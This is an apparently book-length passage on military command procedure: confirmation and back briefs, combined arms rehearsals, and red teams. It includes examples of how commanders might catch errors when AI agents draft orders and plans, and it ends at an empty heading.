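After the commander signs the order, the next check is whether the leaders who must carry it out understand it. A battalion commander who misunderstands a sound order can do as much damage as one who follows a bad order, and rereading the text won't reveal the misunderstanding. So subordinate leaders explain the order to the commander, immediately in a confirmation brief and again some hours later in a back brief.

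A commander uses a confirmation brief or back brief to find out what a subordinate leader understands, whereas in a decision briefing he wants the briefer's answers mainly as evidence about the plan. The leader's understanding matters because he may have to change the plan at night with the radios jammed and nobody to ask. Crissman (2022), in *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*, groups the two briefs with the commander's intent as linked techniques. The commander conveys the mission through the intent, then uses the briefs to check whether subordinates understood it and what part each will play. Crissman, a retired major general, commanded an 850-soldier task force in Iraq in 2007.

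### Repeating the order and explaining a plan

A subordinate leader gives a confirmation brief immediately after receiving the order. He has had no time to plan, so he can only restate what he has just heard about his own mission and those of other units. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 guide, the commander should preferably hear the brief in person, with some of his staff present.

Leaders can easily skip the part of a brief that covers other units. Moshe Dayan, who led Israel's forces in the 1956 Sinai campaign, said he could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, give him 48 hours to reach it, and tell him not to signal for more men or vehicles. Once, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the heavy emphasis on improvisation and the lack of strong control from above. Each brigade commander knew his own task, so a brief limited to that task would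 have gone well despite the poor coordination between brigades.

A back brief comes after subordinate leaders have had time to plan. They speak in turn, each explaining his actions from the start of the mission to the end, so they also hear one another's plans. According to the guide, the commander uses back briefs to clarify his intent early in his subordinates' planning and to find problems in his own concept of operations. For example, if two battalion commanders plan to cross the same bridge at 0400, the fault may lie in the brigade's order.

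A commander can correct a subordinate unit's plan more easily if the back brief takes place before that unit issues its order. In the 72-hour example, the battalions receive the brigade's order at hour 24 and must issue their own by hour 40. A back brief at hour 36 leaves four hours to correct a battalion's plan before the companies see it. If the back brief takes place at hour 42, the commander has to change an order that the companies are already working from.

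### Marine, British and NATO practice

The Marine Corps holds its confirmation brief later than the Army does. Marine Corps University's *Confirmation Brief* places it after a transition brief, in which the planners hand over the plan, and after transition drills, in which the people who will execute the plan practice it on a map or sand table. According to Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose*, the senior commander uses the confirmation brief to check that subordinates understand his intent, to find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and theirs, and to learn how they mean to accomplish the mission. It therefore serves the purposes of both the Army's confirmation brief and its back brief. The Marine commander hears from people who have already practiced the plan, but he has less time than an Army commander to act on what he learns.

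British officers usually use "back-brief" for a conversation that falls between the American confirmation brief and back brief. A subordinate commander gives it after analyzing his mission and before settling on a plan, so his superior hears what he thinks he has to do, and why, while a mistake is still easy to correct. NATO land headquarters also use back-briefs, but their officers come from armies with different habits. A multinational headquarters that asks for a back-brief may get a restatement of the mission from one contingent and a finished plan from another, unless its standing procedures specify which it wants and when.

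### When the Army counted both as rehearsals

American usage has also changed. *Types of Rehearsals*, an Army lessons-learned text from 1991, used "backbrief" for both occasions. Subordinates first repeated to the commander what he wanted them to do and why, and were not to leave the order briefing until they could. Later, ideally at a place overlooking the ground, they told him how they would do it. The Army's 1997 staff manual separated the two and counted both as rehearsals. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a 1998 newsletter that followed that manual, lists five types, beginning with the confirmation brief and the back brief. The Army's 2014 manual lists four types, leaving out the confirmation brief, which its rehearsal chapter mentions only to explain how a back brief differs from it. The 2020 guide lists the same four and covers the confirmation brief separately, as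 part of issuing the order.

Under the newer classification, a battalion can no longer report that it has rehearsed when its leaders have only repeated the order, as it could under the 1997 list.

Units were already relying on the easiest method before then. According to *Types of Rehearsals*, 38 percent of the task forces (battalions reinforced with other units) at the Army's combat training centers used back briefs as their only form of rehearsal. This historical figure doesn't describe current practice, and it measures how often units relied on back briefs, not how well the briefs worked. *Types of Rehearsals* complained that talking through a plan reveals fewer problems than acting it out, a judgment that trainers reached by watching units and did not test. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an older manual on fire support, makes the same complaint.

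### How often intent gets across

In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer and researcher, tested whether subordinates who had briefed their plans to a commander would then act as he wanted. He gave four active-duty battalions a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, using a scenario from the National Training Center in California. Each battalion staff had a week to write its own order. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The company commanders thought the exercise was just practice in developing orders.

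Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, events kept the companies from completing their assigned missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, the companies had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond, and later judged their responses against what he had expected.

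The 16 company commanders each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53 percent) matched their intent. Shattuck thought this count was generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected action by luck. In three more, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, the match rate falls to 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

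These leaders had briefed their plans back and had far more time than a brigade with 72 hours, yet about half of their decisions were not what the commander wanted. Shattuck had no comparison group that skipped the back brief, so his results don't show how much it helped. With only 32 responses, the true rate behind the 53 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent, even if the responses were all independent. A mismatch also isn't always a mistake, since a company commander may see a better answer than his superior expected.

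Officers who matched their commander's intent worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement in the order, and recognized that they had to coordinate with their neighbors before moving. Those who didn't match generally ignored the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned task after a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger purpose at risk, and some waited for more information. In a few cases the two commanders defined a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently, and either could have used the word in a back brief without the other noticing the difference. Matching was not linked to how long an officer had served under the commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months.

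A back brief mostly covers the plan as the leader expects it to unfold. Shattuck's reports described situations in which the plan had not unfolded as expected, which is when a commander most needs subordinates who understand his intent.

### When an agent drafted only the higher order

Suppose a brigade is withdrawing south across a river, and a ridge on the north bank overlooks the only bridge. The commander wants 2nd Battalion to hold the ridge until 1st Battalion has crossed, expected at 0600. An agent drafts the order and gives 2nd Battalion the task "delay the enemy north of the river until 0600". In Army doctrine, a delaying force gives up ground to gain time. The order therefore allows 2nd Battalion to leave the ridge at 0300 and fall back toward the river, fighting as it goes. The enemy could then fire on the bridge from the ridge.

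The 2nd Battalion commander reads the order himself and gives an honest confirmation brief, saying he will trade ground for time and expects to be off the ridge by about 0300. If the brigade commander has worked out the operation in his own head, he will object at once, and the brief will have caught an error in the order as well as tested the battalion commander's understanding of it. Few other checks bring the agent's wording back to the person whose intent it is supposed to express. But if the brigade commander knows the operation mainly from the draft he approved, he will compare the brief with that draft, find that they agree, and accept the brief as accurate.

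Both briefs are checked against the commander's own understanding of the operation, so the intent statement is the part of the order he has most reason to write himself. One brigade commander whose unit Shattuck observed took pride in his written intent statements, but the long one he wrote for that rotation mostly told each unit how to do its job. During an order briefing, a battalion commander asked what his unit's mission was, and the brigade commander replied that if the battalion didn't get this right, a named task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this was arguably the clearer statement of intent. The commander could produce it on the spot because he knew what he wanted. A commander who had only approved an agent's draft might have just read it out again.

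A commander's intent is harder to keep in mind as a standard when it is long. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, reported that trainers too often saw company commanders issue long guidance as their intent, which blurred the line between the intent and the concept of the operation. He thought missions suffered as a result. An agent can write a 484-word statement as easily as a short one, but a subordinate leader can't remember one that long.

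Annexes are a bigger gap because nearly everything the Army wants a confirmation brief to cover appears in the base order. The battalion and brigade commanders can both leave satisfied with the order without having opened its annexes. If the agent put a fuel point on the wrong side of the river in the sustainment annex, the battalion commander has no reason to mention it, and a brigade commander who hasn't read the annex has no reason to ask.

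Specialists can cover some of this in their own briefs. *Backbriefs* requires the fire support officer to identify every specified, implied and critical fire support task after the order, and tells each company commander to hear from his own fire support officer before issuing the company's order. The same arrangement would work for fuel or engineering. The battalion's logistics officer could brief the sustainment annex back to the brigade's logistics officer, who needs to know the subject well enough to notice a fuel point north of a river when the brigade is about to leave that side.

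### When an agent drafted only the subordinate's plan

Suppose the brigade commander wrote the order himself and correctly told 2nd Battalion to hold the ridge. The battalion commander gives the order to an agent, which returns a plan with phases, timings and a list of branches. At the back brief, he presents the plan smoothly from slides.

The brigade commander knows his own order, so he can still check that the battalion stays on the ridge until 1st Battalion is across and doesn't plan to use a road that another battalion needs. But he can't tell whether the battalion commander knows why the ridge matters. If 1st Battalion is still crossing at 0700, a leader who understood his task as holding the ridge "until 0600" will start to leave, and one who understood it as "until they are across" will stay.

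Battalion commanders have always briefed plans that their staffs wrote. Normally, though, the commander gave the staff guidance, chose among its options and argued with it, so the plan reflected his own judgment. He can keep doing this with an AI agent if he picks the course of action before the agent writes it up. If he only reads the finished plan before the meeting, he will just be reciting it in the back brief. The plan may be better than any he would have written, but the back brief will not show whether he understands it.

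The confirmation brief is a more reliable check here, because the battalion commander gives it minutes after hearing the order, before he can consult an agent. But the 2020 guide allows a headquarters that can't brief its subordinates in person to send a digital copy and follow up over the network or by radio. A battalion commander who receives the file at his own command post can have an agent summarize it in a minute, then read the summary over the radio as his confirmation brief.

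### When agents drafted both

If agents drafted both the order and the plan, each leader may judge the other by text that neither of them thought through. The brigade's order contains "delay", so the battalion's agent plans a delay, perhaps with well-chosen positions between the ridge and the river. The battalion commander's brief matches the brigade commander's copy of the order, so neither notices that the enemy will be on the ridge while 1st Battalion is crossing the bridge below it.

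The commander also loses the benefit of several readers when his subordinates brief from summaries written by copies of the same model. Suppose an order misstates his intent, and each of three battalion commanders has a 40 percent chance of restating the passage in a way that alerts him. If they read the order independently, the chance that at least one alerts him is 78 percent. If all three brief from the model's summaries, they will use much the same words, and three briefs may tell him little more than one. If that shared wording has a 10 percent chance of alerting him, his chance of finding the error after all three briefs is still roughly 10 percent.

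Comparing the two documents is still worthwhile, because a program can check that the battalion's timings and boundaries fit the brigade's and will find some conflicts that two tired officers would miss. If the operation goes as written, this check may be enough, since each unit only has to follow its timeline. But Shattuck's company commanders also had orders and plans, and when events departed from them, about half chose something their commander did not want.

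### Making the briefs harder to recite

A commander can change how his subordinates brief without adding a meeting. Each of the following changes makes it harder to succeed by reading aloud, though the case for them is based on training experience and reasoning, not on trials with agent-drafted orders.

**Briefing without notes** takes no extra time and stops a leader from reading an agent's summary aloud. On its own it is a weak test, because he can memorize a page. The students who wrote essays with ChatGPT remembered more of the text once they knew an interviewer would ask about it. The test can also be unfair. *Types of Rehearsals* recommends back briefs when people are tired, and a leader who has been awake for 20 hours may forget a phase line's name and still understand the operation. The commander can let him keep the list of times and names and take away only the prose.

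Briefing from a map shows what a leader means by his words. In the example, the battalion commander can say "delay" without alarming anyone, but when he has to move a marker off the ridge at 0300, everyone can see that this exposes the bridge behind it. He also has to show where the neighboring units are. The 1998 newsletter recommends sketch maps for both kinds of brief and suggests having a sergeant in the command post draw several on butcher paper while the commander is still giving the order. A sketch without the order's graphics works best, because a leader asked to draw an invented phase line on it won't know where to put it, and someone will have to ask where the line came from. Maps also help in a NATO headquarters, where an officer may understand the operation better than he can describe it in English.

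**Changing the conditions** tests whether the leader knows the purpose of his task. The commander can reuse Shattuck's two situations, one in which the leader can't do what the order says and one in which he succeeds early. He might ask what 2nd Battalion would do if 1st Battalion were still crossing at 0700, or if the enemy never came near the ridge. An agent may have listed some of these cases as branches, so the commander should choose a situation that isn't in the plan.

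The answers are useful only if the commander has made his own decision beforehand. Otherwise a confident reply may persuade him that he would have wanted the same thing. Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted some substantially different decisions even with their own answers on record. The leaders should also write their answers at the same time, because if they speak in turn, the last one will have heard all the others.

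The table shows the estimated time for a brigade commander with five battalion commanders, assuming that each ordinary confirmation brief takes five minutes, or 25 minutes in all.

| Change | What it can expose | Extra time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | Reading aloud | None | A leader can memorize the text, and a tired one may forget details he understands |
| Sketch map | Words that two leaders define differently; units and lines in the wrong place | About 10 minutes, if the sketches are ready | Shows little about annexes |
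| Two changed situations, answered in writing | Whether the leader knows the purpose of his task | About 15 minutes, plus 10 of the commander's own time beforehand | Fails if the commander has no answer of his own |

Together these changes lengthen the meeting from 25 minutes to 50. The extra time is less than 3 percent of the 16 hours a battalion has for planning, and the battalion's staff can keep working while its commander is away. If the leaders answered the two situations aloud, one at a time, at five minutes per answer, the questions would take 50 minutes instead of 15.

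Doing the same at the back brief takes more time, since the leaders may have to travel again. A site overlooking the ground makes it easier to see the ridge and the bridge, but going there can take a battalion commander away from his headquarters for hours in the middle of his planning. A commander who has time for only one demanding session should generally hold it before his subordinates leave the order briefing, and use the radio for the back brief. He will learn less about their finished plans, but he will correct their understanding before they start planning.

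Shattuck proposed a longer version for training. The executive officer writes three to five situation reports and films the commander, then each subordinate, reasoning aloud about each one. The commander and each subordinate then meet to compare their recordings. With four reports, five minutes for each answer and a half-hour review with each of five battalion commanders, this takes about four and a half hours. No brigade could spare that time in a 72-hour operation, but it could do the exercise once in garrison and learn which of its leaders interpret "delay" differently from the commander. An agent could save the executive officer work by drafting the situation reports, as long as it doesn't also supply the commander's answers.

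A misunderstanding that survives these briefs may not be checked directly again. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* explains that when subordinate units rehearse the plan together, participants generally don't go over anything already covered in the order, the confirmation briefs or the back briefs, except where the forces are and what they consist of. The 2nd Battalion commander would arrive at that rehearsal with his delay already approved.

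## Rehearsals

A rehearsal is usually the last check before an operation, and the first in which all the units act out the order together. In the main kind, the combined arms rehearsal, a brigade's subordinate commanders walk through the plan on a model or map of the ground and coordinate when and where their units will act. The brigade holds it after the battalions have issued their own orders, so that each commander arrives with a plan. In the 72-hour example, the battalions issue theirs at hour 40, or 1800 on Tuesday, so the first daylight rehearsal is on Wednesday morning, at about hour 54.

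*Rehearsal Scripts*, an appendix to the Army's 1998 newsletter on rehearsals, lists the usual attendees at a brigade rehearsal as the commander, executive officer and primary staff, plus each battalion's commander and operations, intelligence and fire support officers. It allows 1½ to 2 hours, which is rarely enough to rehearse the whole operation, so units start with the most important event.

### One combined arms rehearsal, step by step

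The steps below follow the U.S. Army's 2014 manual, and the 2020 guide keeps the same types, methods and limits.

1. Roll call. The rehearsal director, normally the chief of staff or executive officer, checks that everyone is present with the order and its map graphics, and that units joining the force have arrived or are on schedule. He shows the participants which way the model faces and sets the pace, for example ten minutes at the table for each hour of the operation. The operations officer then reads out the mission, and the commander reads his intent.
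2. Enemy forces. The intelligence officer places the enemy's markers, describes what the enemy will most likely do, and reports which patrols are still out.
3. Friendly forces. The operations officer describes where the combat units start. Each subordinate commander puts down his own marker and states his unit's task, purpose and strength. Supply and medical units give their positions too.
4. First event. The director announces the first event, usually an enemy move, and the intelligence officer moves the enemy's markers. Each commander joins in at the time he expects his own task to begin and drops out when he expects it to end.
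5. Decision points. After each enemy move, the commander judges whether he has reached a point where he must choose. If so, he either continues with the plan or picks a branch and explains why.
6. Branches. When the force has reached the desired end state, the director moves the markers back to an earlier decision point, and the participants act out another branch.
7. Recorder's list. An officer from the operations section notes every change and unsolved problem. At the end he reads out the changes, asks the commander to settle what remains, and estimates when the staff will issue a fragmentary order, a short order that amends the original.

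The director runs the rehearsal from two documents. The execution matrix gives the order of events. The decision support template is a map graphic that marks where and when the commander must make a decision, and which events should prompt it.

Most participants speak for their own unit or specialty. For example, the fire support officer states who fires, when, from where, with what ammunition and to what effect. But the director speaks for any staff section that is absent. If the logistics officer is away, the executive officer, as director, describes the refueling from the matrix, and nobody at the table knows the trucks well enough to correct a mistake.

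The 2014 manual also allowed a rehearsal before the staff had published the annexes, provided the responsible officers knew what was in them. That condition is harder to meet when an agent wrote the annexes.

Units adapt this procedure. In the U.S. Army's 2025 article on rehearsals, Lieutenant Colonel Darrell Fawley describes how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, in which he commanded a squadron, does it. One assistant operations officer lays out all friendly forces, which saves time and keeps the commanders from giving a back brief instead. The intelligence officer then speaks as the enemy in the first person, for example as a named battalion commander who will attack at 0600 with three companies. For each enemy move, the participants state who would see it, how they would report it, and which artillery, aircraft, obstacles and ground troops would respond. Anyone with no part in that move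 stays silent. The intelligence officer ends the exchange by estimating each side's losses.

### Other types and methods

Besides the combined arms rehearsal and the back brief, the Army lists two other types of rehearsal. A support rehearsal covers one function, such as fires or casualty evacuation. The 1998 appendix puts the brigade's logistics rehearsal straight after the combined arms rehearsal because most of the participants are already there. It says the fire support rehearsal usually takes place over the radio, with observers calling in their targets as they would in the operation. In a battle drill or standard procedure rehearsal, soldiers practice a technique such as reacting to an ambush, and they can start before they have an order.

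Units can rehearse by several methods, which trade realism against time and secrecy.

| Method | What the participants do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full dress | Every soldier and vehicle practices on similar ground, first in good light and then in limited visibility | Takes the most time, and the movement may attract the enemy |
| Key leaders | Only the leaders practice, on the actual ground or similar ground | Needs as much secured ground as a full-dress rehearsal |
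| Terrain model | Leaders walk across a scale model or move markers on it | Building the model often takes longest |
| Digital terrain model | Leaders study a three-dimensional image of the area | The enemy may get at it if it is on a network |
| Sketch map or map | Leaders move markers on a large drawing, or on the planning map and its overlay | Hard to run for several levels of command at once |
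| Network | Leaders talk through critical events over the radio or data network | The enemy may be listening |

The terrain model is the most popular method. Leaders walk through their actions on the model in what the Army and NATO headquarters call a rehearsal of concept (ROC) drill. In a multinational force, a ROC drill may reveal a national caveat that the staff overlooked, because each contingent's commander will probably object if the plan sends his marker somewhere his government forbids.

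### Why a rehearsal does not replace a war game

A staff holds a rehearsal after the order is out, to make the chosen plan run smoothly. A war game looks similar, with officers moving markers around a map while one of them plays the enemy, but it takes place before the commander decides, so the staff can find weaknesses in the possible plans while it can still change or drop them. The U.S. Army's guide describes a rehearsal as "a coordination event, not an analysis." The 2014 manual told commanders to change the order only when necessary for the mission to succeed or to reduce risk, because unnecessary changes can confuse units that have already prepared.

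A rehearsal can reveal only so much about the enemy, because the intelligence officer plays the enemy course of action that the commander selected during planning, using the template from the staff's war game. Suppose the staff concluded that the enemy's reserve would come down the eastern road, but it will actually come from the west. At the rehearsal, the enemy marker moves down the eastern road, 2nd Battalion stops it, and the commanders leave more confident in a plan that defends in the wrong direction.

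Staffs made this mistake long before they had AI. But if an agent wrote the enemy assessment, the officer playing the enemy may not know how weak the evidence for the eastern road was, and so can't warn anyone. Fawley's first-person method offers some protection, since an officer who has to think as the enemy commander may realize that he would never use that road. As another remedy, Army trainers in the 1990s suggested adding surprises to fire support rehearsals, such as having the enemy turn north instead of south or appear 500 meters from the planned target. These test whether units can adjust. But if they show that the whole defense faces the wrong way, the commander has to fix it in the 18 hours left before the operation, with his battalions' orders already issued.

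### A move that takes 30 minutes too long

A combined arms rehearsal is best at checking timing. Suppose 3rd Battalion, a mechanized unit, must travel 48 kilometers over open country on the morning of the attack and then pass through a gap that engineers have cleared in a minefield. An agent drafts the order and assumes a speed of 32 kilometers an hour, so the battalion leaves at 1000 and should reach the gap at 1130. The artillery has enough smoke shells to hide the gap for 30 minutes, so the order has it fire smoke from 1130 to 1200.

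The arithmetic is right, but the speed is probably wrong. The Army's 2020 guide gives several speeds for unopposed movement, and it matters which one a planner picks.

| Conditions | Speed (km/h) | Time for 48 km |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked vehicles on roads by day, maximum | 40 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Cross-country by day | 30 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Mechanized or armored force, unrestricted terrain | 24 | 2 hours |
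| Cross-country at night | 18–20 | 2 hours 24 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Mechanized or armored force, restricted terrain | 16 (8 at night) | 3 hours (6 at night) |

None of these is 32. That number appears in the guide as a column heading in a table of how long a line of vehicles takes to pass a point, and an agent or a tired captain could easily mistake it for a planning speed. The guide's own figures for open country also differ, and at 30 kilometers an hour the draft would be off by only six minutes. A battalion commander who has driven these vehicles over similar ground is a better guide than either table to which figure is right.

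Suppose he plans on 24 kilometers an hour. His lead vehicles will reach the gap at 1200, just as the smoke runs out. Each hour of the operation takes ten minutes of table time, so his marker needs 20 minutes to get there, but the draft allows 15. When the fire support officer announces the smoke, 3rd Battalion's marker is still 12 kilometers short of the gap, and for the next five minutes everyone around the model can see the problem. The brigade can then have the battalion leave at 0930 or fire the smoke later.

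Suppose an agent also wrote the battalion's plan from the brigade's order, and the executive officer is reading from an agent's matrix. The battalion commander moves his marker on the schedule he was given. It reaches the gap after 15 minutes, the smoke begins, and the rehearsal appears to confirm the order. Fawley wants the commander to ask questions such as "How long will it take?", but here the answer would be 90 minutes, taken straight from the draft.

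It is better to ask how fast the battalion will drive, and over what ground. An experienced officer may hesitate to say aloud that his whole battalion will average 32 kilometers an hour across fields. He can also have a platoon drive six kilometers of similar ground, which takes 15 minutes at 24 kilometers an hour and a little over 11 at 32. A full-dress rehearsal would also expose the error, whoever wrote the order, because real vehicles would not keep to the times in the matrix.

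A commander who has his own timing can also miss the error. Many rehearsals move from event to event, so if the director announces "3rd Battalion reaches the gap" as the next event, the marker moves to the gap regardless of the time. People will notice the 30-minute error only if the rehearsal follows a clock or the battalion commander interrupts.

*Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, the opening chapter of the 1998 newsletter, offers a way to get independent timings. Units can rehearse from the lowest level up instead of from the brigade down. By the time 3rd Battalion's commander stands at the brigade's model, his companies have practiced their parts and he knows how long they take. But any change the brigade then makes reaches soldiers who have already rehearsed something else. An easier safeguard is for each battalion commander to hand in his main timings before he sees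 the brigade's matrix, so that the executive officer can compare them.

Commanders can also catch swapped phase lines as they move their markers. The Fort Polk staff found this error in its AI drafts. If the order tells a battalion to report at Phase Line Oak and then at Elm, but its marker reaches Elm first, the commander notices as he moves it. An invented line such as Birch will still go unnoticed if the terrain model is built from the agent's graphics.

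### What observers saw at the training centers

Whether rehearsals catch such errors in practice depends on how well units run them. Army observers who watched units in large field exercises reported rehearsal problems in five consecutive half-years, from October 1994 to March 1997:

- Company rehearsals were too often just back briefs.
- Units spent so long building models, and discussing every function in every phase, that they usually ran out of time before they reached the objective. They had never practiced the assault itself.
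- Brigades often left the scheme of artillery fires out of the order. Subordinate units first learned of it at the fire support rehearsal, which became an explanation of the plan.
- Logistics came at the end, if at all. Medical staff had not fixed the locations of aid stations by the time of the logistics rehearsal, and the observers blamed this for unnecessary deaths among the exercises' wounded, particularly scouts.

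These reports are old and were written to list weaknesses. They don't show what share of rehearsals went badly or whether units that rehearsed well did better. A more recent account, From the Green Notebook's *Saber Junction 25* (2026), also describes weak rehearsals. In it, a regimental commander writes that his unit was not good enough at bypass rehearsals or at the drill for breaching obstacles, which cost it speed and combat power. His Stinger teams, who fire shoulder-launched missiles at aircraft, had drilled thoroughly and destroyed four enemy helicopters in the exercise. This is one commander's explanation of his own results, and it concerns practicing techniques more than coordinating a plan.

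Agents could remove some of the faults. An agent can prepare the script, the response checklists and a digital model while the staff does other work, and it will not leave the aid stations out of the matrix. The problem with the artillery rehearsals may get worse. They turned into explanations of the plan because participants arrived without knowing it, and an officer who has only skimmed an agent's annex arrives similarly unprepared.

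### Learning the plan late

Rehearsal makes it somewhat less important who drafted the order, because officers who used to learn the plan by writing it can learn part of it by acting it out. The commanders who must execute an order seldom wrote it anyway, and a rehearsal shows them what a document can't easily convey, such as where their neighbors will be when something goes wrong. Colonel Jack Nix, who led a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division in the 1989 invasion of Panama, said that he and his commanders had an advantage because they had "been part of the rehearsal" and had seen the problems ahead of time.

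Fawley goes further and argues that a detailed rehearsal can make up for much of the damage done by a rushed or incomplete order. His regiment holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year and never skips one, even when time is short. But the regiment plays the enemy at the National Training Center in California and fights on the same desert again and again, so its leaders bring a lot of knowledge to the rehearsal that isn't in the order. A brigade on unfamiliar ground, rehearsing a plan that none of its officers worked out, would probably gain less.

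Acting out a plan also teaches the order of events better than the reasons for them. The battalion commanders learn that the reserve moves when the enemy crosses the river, but not why it waits where it does. Rehearsing the plan's branches helps because the commander has to explain each choice.

The greater difficulty is timing. By hour 54 the platoons have had their orders for more than three hours, and any change has to pass through the battalions and companies to reach them. Moving 3rd Battalion's departure from 1000 to 0930 is easy enough. But if the rehearsal shows that the brigade lacks the fuel for its chosen route, the commander has to reconsider a decision he made at hour 20, and every order written since then depends on it.

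Part of the rehearsal could happen earlier, before the commander signs the order. The executive officer, whom the 2014 manual made responsible for staff rehearsals, could hold a short one at about hour 21. At ten minutes of rehearsal per hour of the operation, covering the three most dangerous hours would take 30 minutes of the roughly four hours the staff has to produce the order. Each section chief would move his own markers and give his own timings without looking at the agent's matrix. A wrong speed found then can be fixed by correcting one line. If a section chief can't say when his unit arrives, the executive officer knows which annex to read first.

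## Red teams

In some larger headquarters, a red team separate from the planners questions the staff's assumptions about the enemy while the commander is still choosing a plan. This has to happen before the rehearsal, which is based on those assumptions. If the staff wrongly expects the enemy's reserve on the eastern road, the units practice stopping it there.

### Red teams, red cells and alternative analysis

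US joint doctrine describes a red team as a trained group that gives the commander an independent way to explore alternatives, including how adversaries and others see the situation. According to the Joint Staff's 2016 doctrine note, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, red teams are meant to help a staff question its assumptions, resist groupthink and guard against surprise.

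The name "red team" causes confusion because "red" usually means the enemy in military language. In the Marine Corps, a red cell plays a thinking enemy, mainly while the staff develops and war-games courses of action, and a red team criticizes the Marines' own plan. In the example, a red cell would work out how to beat the defense on the eastern road, and a red team would ask why the staff expects the enemy there. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, points out that a plan can do well in a war game while resting on a false assumption about supplies or a partner's army. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, June 2026), which replaced the 2019 edition, states that war game results don't validate or invalidate a course of action.

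The US services give red teams very different amounts of attention. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, counted 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps planning manual and ten in the Army's FM 5-0, which has more than 400 pages. According to the Army manual, people with red team training will mostly serve at higher headquarters, where they help frame the problem and take part in the war game. A brigade that wants a red team usually has to form one from its own officers.

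NATO's counterpart to red teaming is alternative analysis, which the *Alternative Analysis Handbook* (NATO, 2017) defines as "the deliberate application of independent, critical thought and alternative perspective to improve decision-making." Any staff officer may use the techniques, and a headquarters doesn't need a standing team. Several of the techniques have people write in silence before anyone speaks, because fluent English speakers tend to dominate NATO meetings. The British equivalent is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), now in its third edition. According to the ministry's *New Red Teaming Handbook published*, the handbook divides its techniques into a quick set for decisions under time pressure and a slower set for complex problems.

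### The Army closes its school

The US Army trained red teams at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Gerber and Oren date the school's founding to 2004, though a U.S. Army (2014) article gives 2006. The Army closed it in 2021 and moved its $2.5 million to other purposes. A former Special Forces commander quoted by Coffee or Die called the decision "shortsighted."

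No successor replaced the red team school. According to Gerber, the remaining training is scattered across service schools and online courses, and many combatant commands disbanded their red teams but kept their red cells. Oren found that Army records in September 2024 listed 235 positions for people with red team training, including those in the National Guard and Reserve. Some of these positions may have been empty, and the school that qualified people to fill them had been closed for three years. Oren wants the Army to reopen a school and to give trained officers red team duties down to battalion level, in addition to their normal jobs.

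Gerber served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, and her account shows that a red team can be right without changing the plans. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team doubted both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners had accepted that the Taliban might return to power and that Assad might survive, but they had no orders to plan for either outcome, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers.

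Gerber proposes a rule requiring red teams to present their findings to the commander and planners to write down why they rejected any of them. She chose both examples herself and doesn't say how often her team challenged an assumption that turned out to be correct.

### Checking the key assumptions

One of the simplest techniques is the key assumptions check. NATO describes four steps, and a brigade's red team could apply them to the eastern road like this:

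1. Write out the line of thinking. The enemy's reserve will come down the eastern road, so 2nd Battalion defends there and one company watches the west.
2. List everything that must be true for this to work, including what nobody wrote down. The plan states that the bridge on the western road can't carry tanks. It doesn't state that the enemy has no bridging equipment nearby, although the conclusion depends on that too.
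3. Pick out the key assumptions, the ones whose failure would wreck the plan. Both of those about the western road qualify.
4. Test each key assumption. The team asks how confident the staff is and why, what information would undermine the assumption, whether it used to be truer than it is now, and how the plan would change if it were false.

The red team needs something different at each step. For the first step it needs only the plan. For the second it needs people who know the subject and did not write the plan, because authors tend to overlook their own assumptions. For the fourth it needs the planners' reasons. If the intelligence officer says that a patrol found the western bridge damaged on Sunday, the team knows to check whether the patrol reached the bridge and whether enemy engineers have been there since.

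If an agent wrote the assessment, perhaps nobody chose the assumption. The agent may have taken the bridge's load limit from an old report or supplied a likely figure because the format had a space for one. When the red team asks the intelligence officer why he assumed it, he can only reread the sentence or think of a reason on the spot. But the team can still ask what the staff would see if the enemy were preparing to use the western road. A drone can photograph the bridge, and the photograph is equally good evidence whether a person or an agent wrote the assessment.

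When the reasons behind assumptions are missing, the red team mainly loses time. Suppose it can check an assumption in 10 minutes when a planner explains where it came from, and in 30 minutes when it has to search from scratch. In two hours, it can check 12 assumptions with explanations and four without them.

A staff can recover some of that time by having the agent list every assumption with the document and paragraph it came from. An officer marks the assumptions he has considered and accepts, and the red team starts with the rest. The list will leave out assumptions that the agent made but did not identify, so the team still has to do the second step itself.

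NATO's handbook illustrates the technique with Israel's plan to defend the Suez Canal before the 1973 war. It lists 11 assumptions behind the plan and marks eight as key. Israel expected 24 to 48 hours of warning, and it expected Egyptian engineers to need another 24 to 48 hours to break through the sand wall on the canal bank. That would have given it two to four days to bring up its reserves. Israel got nine hours of warning, and the engineers cut through the wall in two hours with water jets, so it had about 11 hours.

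This exercise was easier than a real one because its writers knew the outcome. Yet they decided that Israeli intelligence's ability to tell a false alarm from a real attack was not a key assumption, even though Egypt and Syria had hidden their preparations well enough to cut the warning to nine hours. A key assumptions check can therefore fail at the third step, when the team drops the assumption that matters most.

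### The premortem

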